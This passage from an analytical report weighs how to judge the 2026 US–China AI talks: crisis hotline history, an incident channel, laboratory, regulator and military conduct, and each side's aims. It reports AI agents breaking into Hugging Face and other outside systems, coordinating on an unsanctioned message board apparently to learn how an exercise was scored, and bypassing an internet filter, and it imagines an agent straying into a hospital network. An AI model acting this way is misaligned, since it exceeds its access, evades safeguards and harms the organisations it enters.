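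### Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines: the Beijing–Washington hotline, which dates from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces, which dates from 2008. Both have done little or nothing in some crises since then.

In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington said it was a mistake. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. Calls on the hotline went unanswered both times, according to Elmgren and Koh. Jiang Zemin, then China's president, did take a call from Bill Clinton a week after the bombing, but a channel that slow would be useless in an AI incident.

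The military line did no better. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several related military dialogues. It never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link, but Elmgren and Koh describe the line as dormant and effectively unusable. A refused call in February 2023 is stronger evidence. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined to speak to his counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry later said the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation, so faulty equipment was evidently not the reason.

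Even with goodwill, the Defense Telephone Link is slow. Elmgren and Koh report that officials need 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

In 2020, American defence officials learned that the Chinese military genuinely feared a surprise attack that October. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly used the hotline to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Ruhl cites this as one of the few public cases in which a hotline seems to have eased tensions, though he says only that Milley "allegedly" gave this assurance.

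In these five cases, Chinese officials took the call when they were frightened and wanted information, but not when they were aggrieved or wanted Washington to feel their displeasure. Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, but if this one holds, a channel may work better when Beijing needs reassurance than when Washington wants to apologise.

The Soviet comparison is more encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow diplomatic messages were. Before then, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger, and the ambassador later recalled praying that he would not stop on the way. Ruhl lists the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan among the crises in which leaders used the hotline.

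On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent planes towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt. This is close to what an AI incident channel is for, because one side explained a sudden and alarming movement before the other could misread it, and got a useful answer. However, nobody can show that the Soviets would otherwise have misread the flight.

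In December 1979, Jimmy Carter protested the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan over the hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev promptly answered that the Afghan government had invited his troops in. The hotline worked, but Carter did not believe the answer and said on American television that it was false.

Moscow and Washington also set out what the hotline was for in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which covered using it to communicate about accidents and giving advance warning of planned missile launches. Ruhl proposes an equivalent agreement for AI. The two governments took eight years to get from the hotline to the 1971 agreement, even though a near-catastrophe had recently frightened them both.

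### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an autonomous agent built by a Chinese company strays from its task and gets into an Ohio hospital's network. It's 2 p.m. on a winter day in Ohio and 3 a.m. in Beijing.

An incident channel can fail before anyone uses it, because people who don't know they have an AI incident won't report one. Suppose an AI incident stops a hospital's patient records from loading, and the hospital starts sending ambulances elsewhere. The technicians assume that criminals have locked the files for ransom, since such attacks are common.

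If someone does recognise the agent, the news has to reach the government. The hospital may hesitate to report it for fear of lawsuits. In China, the developer may see a problem in its own logs and say nothing for fear of a penalty. Each country's domestic rules determine whether companies have to report such events.

An official must then decide whether the event qualifies. Under Triolo's threshold, it qualified from the moment of entry. A cautious lawyer applying a national security test might first want to know how many patients were at risk, and finding out could take the rest of the day.

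Someone then has to send the message. Beijing could call to say that a Chinese system has escaped control, but a duty officer is unlikely to admit that without permission, and the officials who can give it are asleep. Washington could call to ask about an intrusion, but American intelligence officials may object because the question would reveal how they traced it. In most cases the victims will probably notice first, so a channel that handles only admissions by the country of origin would miss the more common case, in which the affected country calls to ask.

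The channel also needs competent staff, because a quick answer is of little use if the operator can't reach an interpreter or an engineer. The Americans need to know what the agent was supposed to be doing, which accounts it is using and how to stop it, but the Chinese company will want to protect details of its model. Triolo told VOA that a channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information, so it would help if negotiators agreed in advance on a short form listing the minimum facts to share.

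The Chinese official says that this is an accident and that the developer will shut the agent down at 3.40. The Americans must decide whether to believe this. The activity stops at 3.40, and the hospital can begin to recover whatever they decide. But the Americans have learned only that the caller can control the agent, and an attacker could also stop an attack on schedule. Previous notices that turned out to be true would help the official's case more than any assurance given that night, which is another reason to use the line for small things.

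Last, the explanation has to reach whoever is choosing a response. An engineer in one agency may accept it while the president's advisers see only "Chinese origin" in an intelligence report.

That makes seven steps: recognising the incident, reporting it, classifying it, sending the message, answering it, believing it and passing it on. If each succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds with probability

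0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

slightly less than half the time. At 99% for each step it would be about 93%. The numbers are invented, and in practice the steps aren't independent, because the same hostility that makes an official slow to call makes the recipient slow to believe. They do show why a good telephone is a small part of a good channel.

If the hospital were in China and the agent were American, Washington would have to explain what happened and Beijing would be the aggrieved side, as was the case after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

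### Measuring whether the channel works

Outsiders could judge most of this from five indicators. Neither government is known to have published any of them for the AI channel.

1. Named contacts: each side designates a post to send and receive messages, with deputies and cover at night. The governments could keep the names secret and still confirm that people hold the posts.
2. Test calls: these tell most when they come without warning, at weekends and during holidays. Washington's working day falls almost entirely in Beijing's night, so a test at a convenient hour for one side is a hard test for the other.
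3. Answer times: the clock should stop when someone who understands the message acknowledges it. The slowest answer matters more than the average.
4. Joint exercises: officials rehearse an invented incident from discovery to decision, which tries out classification and internal relay as well as the line. An exercise can't test belief very well, since everyone knows that nobody is attacking.
5. Real notifications: these are the best evidence, especially if the recipient did something as a result. Small notices count, because they show that officials are willing to send unwelcome news.

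Test calls look like the easiest of these to interpret, but a clean record proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose that officials make one test call a month for a year and all twelve succeed. Let *p* be the true chance that a call fails. The chance of twelve successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹². The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it one time in twenty:

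(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

If all twelve monthly test calls in a year succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the line's failure rate is still above 20%. One failure among the twelve raises that limit to about 34%. Getting it below 5% would require 59 successful tests without a failure, which would take almost five years of monthly tests or fourteen months of weekly ones. Getting it below 1% would require 299. Operators on the US–Soviet hotline exchanged test messages every hour, a pace that reaches 299 in under two weeks.

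This arithmetic assumes that a real call resembles a test call, and the history above gives good reason to doubt it. A test the week before the balloon appeared in 2023 might well have gone perfectly. Tests in quiet months are worth running because equipment, staffing and training can all fail, but no number of them will reduce the uncertainty about whether a minister will allow anyone to answer.

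Governments can test the channel in conditions somewhat closer to a crisis by keeping to the test schedule when relations sour. WPXI reported in *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* that three US government bodies warned American companies about growing risks in China on 30 November 2026, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "malicious smearing" the next day. A routine test that both sides completed that week would have been as good evidence that the channel works as several tests in October, although the dispute was much milder than a crisis in which people had died.

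If a channel carries no real notifications, there may have been no incidents to report, or the channel may be dead. Silence is stronger evidence of a dead channel when a working one would have carried more notices. Suppose an observer thinks the channel is equally likely to be working or dead, and that a working channel would carry an average of three notices a year, arriving at random. A working channel would then be silent in only about 5% of years, so after one silent year the observer should be roughly 95% confident that the channel is dead. If qualifying incidents instead happen once every five years on average, a working channel would be silent in 82% of years, and a silent year should raise the observer's confidence that the channel is dead only from 50% to 55%.

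The threshold for using the channel therefore also determines whether anyone can tell if it works. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access by an agent, should produce regular traffic, so silence would be a warning. If the threshold were serious harm, years could pass without a call, and the silence would not show whether the channel worked. Routine exchanges of the kind Elmgren and Koh recommend avoid much of this problem, because a missed weekly message would be noticed within a week.

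Secrecy makes it harder for the public than for officials to judge whether the channel works, because officials at least know what they have sent. Outsiders can count the incidents that companies and victims disclose, and ask whether any that crossed between the two countries should have led to a notice, but they can't see whether one was sent. The governments could resolve this by publishing yearly counts of tests, missed tests and notices sent, even when a count is zero, without revealing what any message said.

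## Success as changed behaviour by laboratories, regulators and militaries

By the third standard, the talks succeed only if somebody acts differently because of them, for instance if a company holds back a model it would have released, or an air force keeps an approval step it had planned to remove. Even a channel that passes every test is only preparation for such changes. The case for this standard is that AI harms people through what companies and armed forces do with it, so promises that don't change their conduct can reassure people but add little safety. Changed conduct is also about the furthest effect of the talks that outsiders can hope to observe.

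Changed behaviour is a demanding standard for these talks. Washington and Moscow owned the missiles they negotiated over, but private companies build most of the AI systems that Bessent and He Lifeng discuss, and neither man can run the companies' tests for them. Washington has to persuade its companies, attach conditions to its purchases or get Congress to legislate. Beijing has more direct control because it reviews models before release. Armed forces take orders from the negotiating governments, but they keep most of what they do with AI secret.

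Any claim of change also needs a baseline, which is November 2023 for the talks as a whole and May 2026 for the revived talks. Laboratories and armed forces changed a good deal between those dates, while the two governments held no formal talks on AI for most of that time.

### Laboratories

A laboratory that changed its behaviour might start testing models for dangerous abilities before release, publish a framework stating which results would stop a release, or tell outsiders when an AI agent had escaped its limits. Some laboratories already did some of this before the talks began. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first safety framework in September 2023, two months before Biden and Xi met in California.

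On 21 May 2024, a week after the Geneva session, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish safety frameworks. The Geneva talks probably did not bring this about, since Britain and South Korea had organised the summit and a single day of official talks is unlikely to have persuaded a Chinese company to sign a week later.

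American companies mostly test their own models. CAISI also has agreements with the major US laboratories to evaluate models before release, as Elmgren and Koh note. In China, the Cyberspace Administration oversees a security assessment before release. Outsiders can't tell from the existence of an assessment whether it covers the dangers on the bilateral agenda, such as a model's ability to break into networks.

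The talks could plausibly influence testing. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that Bessent expected both sides to exchange best practices for it. The exchange would be an output, while the outcome would be a developer in one country adopting a test that officials from the other had described. Even then, the developer might not say where the idea came from. A Chinese company would have a reason to present a borrowed test as its own. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

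The two countries differ most visibly in what their laboratories disclose. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. No Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have made a comparable admission. Chinese agents may have stayed within their limits, or their developers may have missed a breach or kept quiet about one.

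### Regulators

The most useful change a regulator could make is to require companies to report serious incidents, since officials can't pass on information they don't have. Elmgren and Koh judged in 2026 that incident reporting was underdeveloped in both countries. A new reporting duty that mentioned notifying a foreign government would be unusually good evidence that the talks had an effect, because a purely domestic rule would have little need for such a clause. Neither country is known to have adopted a reporting duty that includes one.

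China has done more on emergency planning. Its national plan that lists AI security incidents dates from 2025, during the freeze, so official talks are very unlikely to have prompted it directly. Xi has repeatedly called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and Elmgren and Koh report that he recently singled out "technological loss of control". Emergency planning looks like a domestic priority that the Chinese government would have pursued anyway. It may help the talks, since a ministry with an emergency plan has someone who can take a call about an incident.

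The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to set standards for responding to AI incidents. The State Department has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Elmgren and Koh expect will deal with models capable of serious cyberattacks. In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before release.

That order came within weeks of the Beijing summit, where Trump said he and Xi discussed "guardrails" on AI. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), read the order as a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of new models. Elmgren and Koh, describing what appears to be the same order, trace it to Anthropic's limited release of a model called Mythos, which also worried the Chinese experts they deal with. One American company's product may therefore have separately moved both governments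 in the same direction.

### Armed forces

American policy on autonomous weapons is fairly easy to follow. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon last revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, so this baseline predates the talks by ten months. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the Congressional Research Service as saying that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each strike, and campaigners for "meaningful human control" want something much stronger.

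Since then the Pentagon has mostly moved towards more autonomy. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the document, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says humans currently initiate actions, but it envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

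On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, and it isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon met it. The update had to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which requires obedience to commanders but could still allow a great deal of automation. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House also promised that systems in the field would be "robust, steerable, controllable".

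The same memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Anthropic had sought a contractual assurance that the armed forces would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon could use it for any lawful purpose. The company sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude. A practical test of the human control commitment may be whether the Pentagon will now sign a contract with a limit like the one Anthropic wanted.

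Five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, and Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would set up its own component. Hegseth had already begun the reorganisation by ordering a single manager for unmanned systems, which Williams (2026) covered in July in *Under new management*.

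On 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, the officials building the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command sent senior commanders a one-page memo of deadlines. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that they want a nominee to lead the command by 7 January 2027 and a first operating capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

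None of this breaks a promise about human control. The command's stated mission is to build cheap unmanned systems at scale, and a person can still approve every shot from an unmanned boat. Approving each shot gets harder when a few operators supervise thousands of boats, so the number of machines per operator would be a better indicator of human control than the command's name. Vincent mentions no rule on this in describing the memo.

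The published baseline for China is the foreign ministry's *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which called for weapon systems to stay under human control. Xi's remarks on human control in 2026 were therefore not a new Chinese position, even if he meant them to cover weapons. The paper sets out what China wants from all countries but reveals little about what Chinese officers do.

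Evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is much thinner. Liao's judgement that it wants AI to speed up its decisions concerns its aims, and the procurement notices, military journals and parades that outside researchers study also tend to show what the PLA would like to have. China has no publicly known counterpart to Directive 3000.09. On nuclear command, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has called a total ban on AI unrealistic and instead proposed detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. His view isn't official, but it suggests that informed people in Beijing expect some AI in nuclear systems, whatever the leaders said at Lima.

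American conduct looks worse than Chinese conduct in the public record, partly because the record covers much more of it. Reporters obtained the Pentagon's doctrine and memo, and a company took its dispute with the government to court. If the PLA had adopted the same doctrine in the same month, outsiders would probably not know.

### Whether the commitments asked for much

Even if both militaries kept their promises on human control for ten years, the talks might not have changed their behaviour, because neither may ever have wanted to do what it promised not to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this problem for treaties in general in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They started from the finding that states mostly comply with their agreements, even without punishment for cheating, and argued that states may choose agreements that are easy to keep.

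They compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Their term for the difficulty of the music is *depth*: how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more tempting it is to cheat, and the heavier the punishment needed to prevent it. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no treaty. In the usual notation for such models, let *G* be what a country gains by cheating for one period, *L* what it loses in each period of punishment afterwards, *T* the number of those periods and *δ* the value today of a dollar received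 next period. The treaty holds if

*G* ≤ *L* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

Downs and colleagues set *δ* at 0.95. Two periods of punishment make the bracket about 1.85, which is enough to support a tariff cut of 5%. Permanent punishment raises the bracket only to 19, which supports a cut of at most about 37%. For deeper cuts, a state gains by cheating whatever the other side does.

They found the same pattern in arms control. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers near the existing level, and the second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Later treaties cut much deeper, but by then the Soviet state was collapsing, so it's hard to say what Moscow would have done without them.

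That last difficulty also applies to the human control commitments. Downs and colleagues allow two rough ways to estimate what a state would have done without the agreement, using either its policy when it signed or the direction in which that policy was moving. The two estimates can differ for these commitments.

| Commitment | Compared with policy at the time | Compared with where policy was heading |
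|---|---|---|
| Lima, United States | No departure, since Washington had promised more | Probably none |
| Lima, China | New as a public statement, with launch procedures unknown | Unknown |
| Shenzhen, United States | Little or none | Possibly large |
| Shenzhen, China | Little, on paper | Possibly large, if the PLA plans to remove people to save time |

In June, five months before Bessent described the Shenzhen commitment, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Bessent's wording on major military actions requires hardly more than that. But if the armed forces are moving towards the "completely autonomous systems" of the April doctrine, a promise to keep people involved might constrain them later. That would depend on what "involved" means, because a person who only monitors actions that AI has initiated is arguably involved.

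If Shenzhen turns out to be deep, the tariff model gives little reason to expect compliance. The natural punishment for a violation would be for the other side to automate as well, but it could do this only if it noticed the violation.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes belong to what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, whose members treat non-compliance mostly as a problem to manage. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) appeared three years before the criticism but contains much of an answer to it. They accept that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and present a tendency to comply as a working assumption. Their main point is that a government's interests can change both before and after it signs an agreement. Officials discover and revise their country's interests while negotiating. Afterwards, the bureaucracy follows the agreement by default, and anyone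 who proposes breaking it must work hard to persuade others. Other countries also come to expect compliance, so the same act has worse consequences for the country than it would have had before the agreement.

Their example is missile defence. Without the treaty restricting such systems, the Soviet Union could have built one and the United States would have done the same. If the Soviet Union had built it in breach of the treaty, it would have endangered cooperation in every area. They also say that loose agreements, which people often dismiss as the lowest common denominator, may be the start of "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem".

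This reply works better for Lima than for Shenzhen. After Lima, a Chinese or American officer who wanted to automate a launch decision would have to explain why that didn't contradict a sentence both governments had published. Shenzhen produced no such sentence, so a Pentagon lawyer has no text to interpret and a Chinese staff officer may never have heard of the commitment. Chayes and Chayes were also writing about treaties, which are legally binding and which many agencies examine before signature. Neither commitment is a treaty, and nothing public suggests that agencies in either capital vetted Bessent's version of Shenzhen beforehand.

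If Chayes and Chayes are right, officials should gradually make the commitments more exact without any threat of penalties, perhaps along the lines of Sun's operational rules. Downs and colleagues would expect the commitments to stay vague unless monitoring and penalties were added too, as happened in world trade, where governments accepted more demanding rules and made retaliation for violations nearly automatic. Two years after Lima, neither government has published anything more exact about nuclear weapons. That fits what Downs and colleagues would expect, but it's a weak test because the governments weren't holding formal AI talks for most of that time.

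Both schools could agree that compliance may not be enough. Chayes and Chayes cite the whaling nations, which kept to their convention's catch limits while the whale population crashed because the limits were too high. The Lima promise has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover the warnings a leader would act on.

### Pauses, breaches and the White House accord

Several American laboratories changed their behaviour in the summer and autumn of 2026, around the time the talks resumed, but the timing alone does not show that the talks caused the changes.

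OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the exercise was scored.

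On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems from misconfigured tests. On 31 August the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

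A larger pause followed in September. By the 25th, the day Xi's visit ended, OpenAI had said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. In its report, OpenAI traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, but in both accounts OpenAI was reacting to the behaviour of its own agents.

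Bessent also proposed a notification mechanism to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. If OpenAI had not given its reasons, someone could have argued persuasively from the shared date that the talks had influenced the company. The August pauses are harder to connect with the talks because they came before any publicised session of the dialogue that the leaders agreed on in May.

Then, on 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking. They also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, an outside auditor assess them, and an independent board committee provide oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common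 testing method and appoints no common auditor.

No signatory is publicly known to have cited the Washington summit as a reason for the accord, which came four days after the summit ended. A connection is still plausible, because an agent that breaks into foreign systems is the kind of incident the channel is for, and Washington might have wanted to show Beijing that it could control its own companies. Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's wording on hacking to the breaches that three of the signatories had disclosed. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, and at the time of the summit he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to Head Topics.

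The content of the accord also counts against a connection. According to the published summaries, the findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a company to report a breach to the government, let alone to Beijing. Negotiators who wanted the accord to support an incident channel would presumably have started with such a requirement. Companies had also made such pledges before the 2026 dialogue. In December 2024, during the freeze, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed the voluntary *AI Safety Commitments* of China's AI Industry Alliance, which cover safety teams, testing and risk management. Most likely, the breaches alarmed the companies, the White House and the negotiators, and each responded in their own way.

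Downs and colleagues' question also applies to the accord. They point out that most cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. Similarly, AI developers were already testing their own models and publishing assessments before they signed the accord. The outside auditor and the board committee seem to be bigger departures from existing practice, but the companies set dates for them only on 3 December. They agreed then to have an internal team and an auditor by the end of the month, and to aim for a board review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

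If the companies keep to those dates, their audits may reveal breaches they would otherwise have missed, and there would be more to report through an incident channel. The accord would then have helped the talks, even if the talks did nothing to bring it about.

### Who could see a change

Any newspaper reader can see some changes, but detecting others would require examining the software. The table sorts examples by the minimum access an observer would need.

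| | Visible from outside | Visible to intelligence services | Would need inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Published frameworks, delayed releases, admitted breaches | Breaches that a company has hidden | Whether internal controls work as described |
| Regulators | Laws, emergency plans, new offices | Private instructions to companies | Whether companies' incident reports are complete |
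| Armed forces | Published directives, new commands, purchases | Exercises, deployments, secret doctrine | Whether the software waits for a person's approval |

Intelligence may not establish whether a military is keeping a promise to have humans approve attacks. An intelligence service may watch a Chinese exercise and learn that drones attacked within seconds of finding a target. That speed suggests automation but doesn't prove it, since an officer could have approved the whole attack in advance. Governments also rarely publish such findings, so the public would have only a minister's statement about whether the other side was keeping its word.

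Both human control commitments depend on the last column. Two drones can look identical in a satellite photograph even if only one needs human approval to fire, and engineers can remove that requirement with a software update. Even physical limits have been hard to check. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size of warships, but the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics limited its response to some of those it knew about.

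Inspectors who could read targeting software might be able to tell whether the militaries had changed their behaviour, but they would also learn how to defeat the software, so neither military is likely to let them in. The governments could publish their own rules instead. The Pentagon could release its current targeting doctrine, which is unclassified, though the public has only an outdated 2018 version. If the updated Directive 3000.09 required a person's approval for major military action, that commitment would at least be part of the rules American officers work under. A Chinese directive on the same subject would be more significant, because outsiders have never been able to read one.

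## Success as each government's own national interest

Some people see talks with a rival as another way to compete with it. By this fourth standard, a session succeeds if it leaves their own country better placed against its rival, since a change in conduct can help one country more than the other. If a Chinese laboratory adopted an American safety test, an American applying this standard would ask whether the test slowed the laboratory down or made its products easier to sell abroad.

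### What Washington wants

Two weeks after the 2024 talks, Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official who heads an institute at Purdue University, measured success by US national interest. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024) quotes her as saying the point was "advancing our strategic interests". Her "ultimate measure of success" was whether Americans could "innovate faster, smarter, and better in AI", so that the United States and its trusted allies set the norms and standards for regulating it.

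By her measure, the talks could make little difference. How fast American companies innovate depends on their chips, money, electricity and researchers, and a day of talks with Chinese officials changes none of these. The talks could help with standards if other countries copied whatever testing methods the two sides discussed, and they could hurt if American negotiators accepted limits. A session that produced nothing would be roughly neutral.

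Bessent wants the same lead but sees a separate purpose for the talks. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 10 November he told an audience in New York to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, and described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Ten days later CNBC asked him how Washington could agree military limits with China while racing against it. He said they were "very different" matters. The Epoch Times quoted him as saying of the race, "We must stay ahead." He said the human control commitment had "nothing to do with competition".

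He has used the lead in two arguments that don't fit together easily. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May he said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. In November he said that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the second argument, the lead provides most of the protection, so talks matter much less. The first argument has some support, since an American model, Mythos, alarmed Chinese experts. But Beijing had put AI incidents in its national emergency plan the year before Mythos appeared, so it had reasons of its own to worry.

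Other Americans who want to stay ahead would accept some limits on US AI in exchange for an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to preserve the lead. He also wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" (quoted by Brookings). Those constraints would count as a loss by Giuda's measure. Trump seems closer to Giuda's view. The day after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News).

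### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government publishes no list of aims for the talks, but its spokesmen and the scholars close to it repeat the same few demands.

China's oldest demand is relief from American technology restrictions. In January 2025 Guo Jiakun accused Washington of depriving developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress, and said that AI "should not be a game for wealthy nations" (Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*). The demand concerns the whole relationship, and Beijing has not publicly made it a condition of the AI dialogue. Sun Chenghao told AFP in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere (TAG24).

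Treatment as an equal comes up at least as often. In Shenzhen, Xi described a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026). Some Chinese observers rank this above the material disputes. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the economist David Daokui Li said the most significant advance was that the US recognized China as an equal partner, and he called the trade, financial and technology conflicts minor matters (TV3, *„Istorinis proveržis“ santykiuose*, "'Historic breakthrough' in relations"). Li was not talking about AI, on which official talks were then frozen. But if Beijing shares his ranking, it gains something valuable just from holding the 2026 dialogue.

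Beijing also wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Guo said so on 28 September, three days after the Washington summit, and called the talks with the United States an "important pathway" towards global governance (Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Cai Cuihong wrote in May that global AI governance must include the Global South and must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, and a dialogue between only Washington and Beijing is in some tension with that. CICIR took nearly the opposite line that month and argued that only China and the United States could move the rest of the world towards an effective framework.

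Cai rejected any risk framework that Washington had defined alone. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she also wrote that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services (which Washington restricted six months later) or the movement of researchers as security matters.

### The two lists compared

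| American aim | Chinese aim | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misunderstandings and give warning of serious incidents | Incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning | Both can succeed |
| Keep powerful models away from non-state actors | Limit cyberattacks and protect critical infrastructure | Both can succeed |
| Innovate faster at home | Receive treatment as an equal | Indifferent |
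| Stay ahead of China | Get relief from technology restrictions | Opposed |
| Set norms and standards with allies | Give the UN a central role and reject any framework defined by Washington alone | Opposed |

Negotiators have mostly limited the agenda of the 2026 dialogue to the two governments' compatible aims and kept the opposed ones out. The talks can therefore go well while both governments fail to get what they want most.

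The American interest in innovation and the Chinese interest in status do not conflict, because Bessent can treat He Lifeng as an equal without slowing American laboratories. They would conflict if Beijing took equality to include access to American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos, and Brookings quotes Triolo's description of such access as "politically radioactive" in the United States.

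One country can be ahead in AI only if the other is behind. Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, has said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). He doesn't speak for the government, but Chinese officials would very likely agree.

The disagreement over norms may be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. Brookings favours an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel", in which each government shares its methods and adopts whatever it finds useful, and neither makes its own conduct depend on the other's. The two countries could then run similar tests without settling who had written the standard.

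### The chip controls of 16 November 2026

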